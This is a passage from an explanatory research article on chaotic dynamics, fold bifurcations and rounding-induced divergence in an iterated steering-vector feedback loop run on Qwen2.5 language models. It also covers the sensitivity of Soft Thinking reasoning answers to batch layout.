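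The meaning of the steering vector has little effect on whether chaos occurs. In one scan, three random vectors made 7.6% to 12.5% of the settings chaotic, compared with 6.8% for the philosophy vector. Chaos also persists when the prompt changes, but it occurs at different settings. Across 19 prompts, 5.9% to 14.9% of the settings were chaotic, but the chaotic regions for the other prompts overlapped the original one by only 1% to 37%. A map of the chaotic settings for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to those for another.

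Even a prompt of a single random vector produced chaos, so it is unclear how much the result depends on the loop rather than on the model. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes a different loop, in which a model repeatedly replaces tokens arranged in a ring. A sharp transition appeared at a precise temperature, but adding one token that marks the start of a text cut the share of the ring held by a single token from 74.4% to 24.1%. Vera Zúñiga concluded that the transition was a property of the probe, and recommends varying the model and the loop separately to see which results change.

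Chaos appears in Jones's loop with most models and prompts, so its presence seems to come largely from averaging and feeding back the output. Where it occurs and what text it produces depend on the particular model and prompt.

### Predicting the time spent near a vanished cycle

At a temperature of about 0.77, the two-step "is it" cycle exists only up to a steering strength of 0.06279827, where it vanishes in a fold. Jones looked at the state every second step, once per trip around the old cycle. This turns the cycle into a fixed point of a new map, called a return map.

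Jones computed the first and second derivatives of this map at the fold. Along the critical direction, they give

v(n+1) = v(n) + 4.83ε + 25.4v(n)²,

where v is the position, n counts trips and ε is how far the steering strength is past the fold. This is the fold's normal form, the simplest equation with the same behavior near the bifurcation. Its coefficients come from the model, not from fitting observed trajectories.

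The table gives the number of trips needed to cross a fixed interval around the slowest point. The last column gives the prediction of the linear approximation at that point, which includes only the constant drift 4.83ε.

| Steering past the fold | Measured trips | Normal form | Constant drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 144 | 144 | 542 |
| 0.00001 | 71 | 71 | 163 |
| 0.00003 | 34 | 34 | 54 |
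| 0.0001 | 14 | 14 | 16 |

The linear approximation is worst near the fold, as in the earlier examples of ghosts. The normal form also uses derivatives at a single point, but it keeps the quadratic term, which speeds up the escape.

Jones then tested the method on four other folds, recording the forecasts for each of two rounds before running the test trajectories. In 42 of 48 cases, the predicted time was off by at most one iterate of the return map. All six misses came from one fold of a six-step cycle, where the state crossed 3.1% to 5.2% faster than predicted.

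The score of 42 combines two rounds with different main forecasts. In the first round, the main forecast iterated the equation above and was right in 23 of 24 cases. A smooth approximation was right in all 24, so Jones made it the main forecast for the second round, where it was right in 18 of 24. Some tests were easy, because seven of the first 24 forecasts were for five iterates or fewer.

These tests started the state at chosen points near the vanished cycle. When the loop runs freely, the state leaves this region and returns at a point that the normal form does not predict. Forecasts made from the measured return point had a median error of 4% to 8%, but errors for single passages reached 71%. The normal form therefore describes the slow region well, but not the whole loop.

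### Cycles that a computer proved

Jones also proved that three of the cycles exist and attract nearby states. The proofs use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that must contain the exact value, so rounding cannot create a false cycle. They cover the full model, with all 24 layers and 151,936 tokens.

One proof concerns an eight-step cycle. The other shows that "is it" and "The existence" are both attracting cycles at the same temperature and steering strength. For these two, the bounds on eight trips around each cycle were good enough to prove attraction, but the bounds on one or two trips were not, because some disturbances may grow before they shrink.

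The proofs guarantee convergence to a cycle only from states extremely close to it. For "is it", the proof covers only states whose coordinates all lie within about 10⁻²⁰⁵ of the cycle's computed position. This distance is far below the rounding error of an ordinary simulation, so the proofs do not determine which cycle the usual starting state reaches. There is also no proof that any of the chaotic attractors stays chaotic forever.

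### A test with rounding errors

The same program can give slightly different results depending on whether a graphics processor handles a request alone or with others. The grouping, called the batch layout, can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, and because each addition rounds the result, a different order can change the total. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) credits He and Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this cause in 2025.

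Jones tested the difference between periodic and chaotic loops in Qwen2.5-0.5B by running 192 periodic and 192 chaotic settings twice from the same starting state, changing only the batch layout. Over the last 500 of 1,500 steps, the most probable tokens differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the periodic ones.

The Lyapunov exponent explains the timing. A relative difference of 10⁻¹⁶ that grows at a rate of 0.3 per step reaches 1% after about 107 steps. In the chaotic loops, the median time to reach 1% was 0.91 times the predicted time. When Jones kept the shapes of the calculations the same, the two runs were bit-for-bit identical, so rounding alone had caused the difference.

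These runs used double precision, about 16 significant digits. In bfloat16, a much coarser format common in practice, the runs separated within one or two steps at almost every setting, including the periodic ones. Even in double precision, more than 10% of the periodic loops separated after Jones moved the state by a relative distance of 10⁻⁹ or more. Jones suspects that these states crossed into another basin.

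### When the context grows

Jones's loop keeps its prompt fixed and carries only one vector from each step to the next. In ordinary generation, every new token joins the context, so the state grows and the same map does not apply at every step. Jones therefore does not claim that ordinary generation is chaotic in the sense used here.

A longer memory does not necessarily make the loop less chaotic. Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at more than four in five of the temperatures tested when it received its last 8 or 16 averaged vectors, compared with one in three when it received only the last one. However, these longer windows still had a fixed length.

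Soft Thinking itself has a growing context. It keeps only the most probable tokens in each average, and after the reasoning phase it writes the answer in ordinary tokens. Jones ran this pipeline with Qwen2.5-7B on 256 grade-school math problems, once in batches of 8 and once in batches of 16. The final answer differed between the two runs on 21% of the problems. When both runs received the same recorded vectors, it differed on only 6%, so the feedback accounted for much of the difference.

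This sensitivity did not come only from using averages, since feeding back just the most probable token changed 17.6% of the answers, a rate Jones could not distinguish statistically from 21%. A possible reason is that a model usually makes almost the same prediction after receiving such an average as after receiving the most probable token alone, as Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*.

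Ordinary step-by-step reasoning that always picked the most probable token changed only 2.3% of the answers. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) finds that rounding changes this method's output when the top two tokens have almost equal scores. Otherwise the model picks the same token, although small differences can remain in the values it stores for earlier tokens.

The high rate for Soft Thinking also reflects how poorly the pipeline worked with this model. With Soft Thinking, the model answered only 22% to 30% of the problems correctly, compared with 89% with ordinary reasoning. In three models trained for reasoning, which answered 74% to 90% correctly, changing the batch layout altered 14.5% to 28.9% of the Soft Thinking answers. Nearly all of these changes came from problems where at least one run reached a length limit. When both runs finished within the limit, only 3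 of 480 answers changed.

Chaos in the simplified loop did not predict wrong answers in ordinary sampled generation either. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose loop was chaotic, but the gap disappeared after Jones accounted for problem difficulty.

### Looser uses of "bifurcation" and "chaos"

In Jones's experiments, a bifurcation occurs when a change in temperature or steering creates, removes or destabilizes a cycle. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, instead calls a prompt "bifurcating" if at least two of its sampled completions are correct and at least two are false. Akarlar gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 61 prompts, sampled 20 completions of each at a temperature of 0.7, and found that 27 prompts met this criterion. For example, some completions gave Naypyidaw as the capital of Myanmar and others gave Yangon.

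The parameters are the same for all these completions. The completions differ because the program draws tokens at random, and flips of a biased coin would vary in the same way. If each completion independently had a 30% chance of being correct and a 70% chance of being false, the prompt would meet Akarlar's definition 99% of the time.

Akarlar also tested whether false answers behave like an attractor, by copying internal activity from one completion of a prompt into another. At the most effective layer for each direction, copying from a false completion turned 87.5% of correct completions false, while copying from a correct completion turned 33.3% of false ones correct. Akarlar interprets this as a false-answer basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. But even without copying, only 10.4% of new completions of these prompts were correct. Akarlar does not compare the 87.5% with the rate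 of false answers without copying, so it is hard to tell how much of the asymmetry comes from a basin.

"Chaos" is also used more loosely. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) applies the term to rounding errors that grow from layer to layer, which can happen in a single pass without feedback. *Chaos in reason* (2026) treats generated text and internal states as trajectories, by analogy with chaotic systems. Both papers describe sensitivity to small changes, but a bifurcation analysis also requires a defined map, a parameter to vary, and long-run behaviors to compare.
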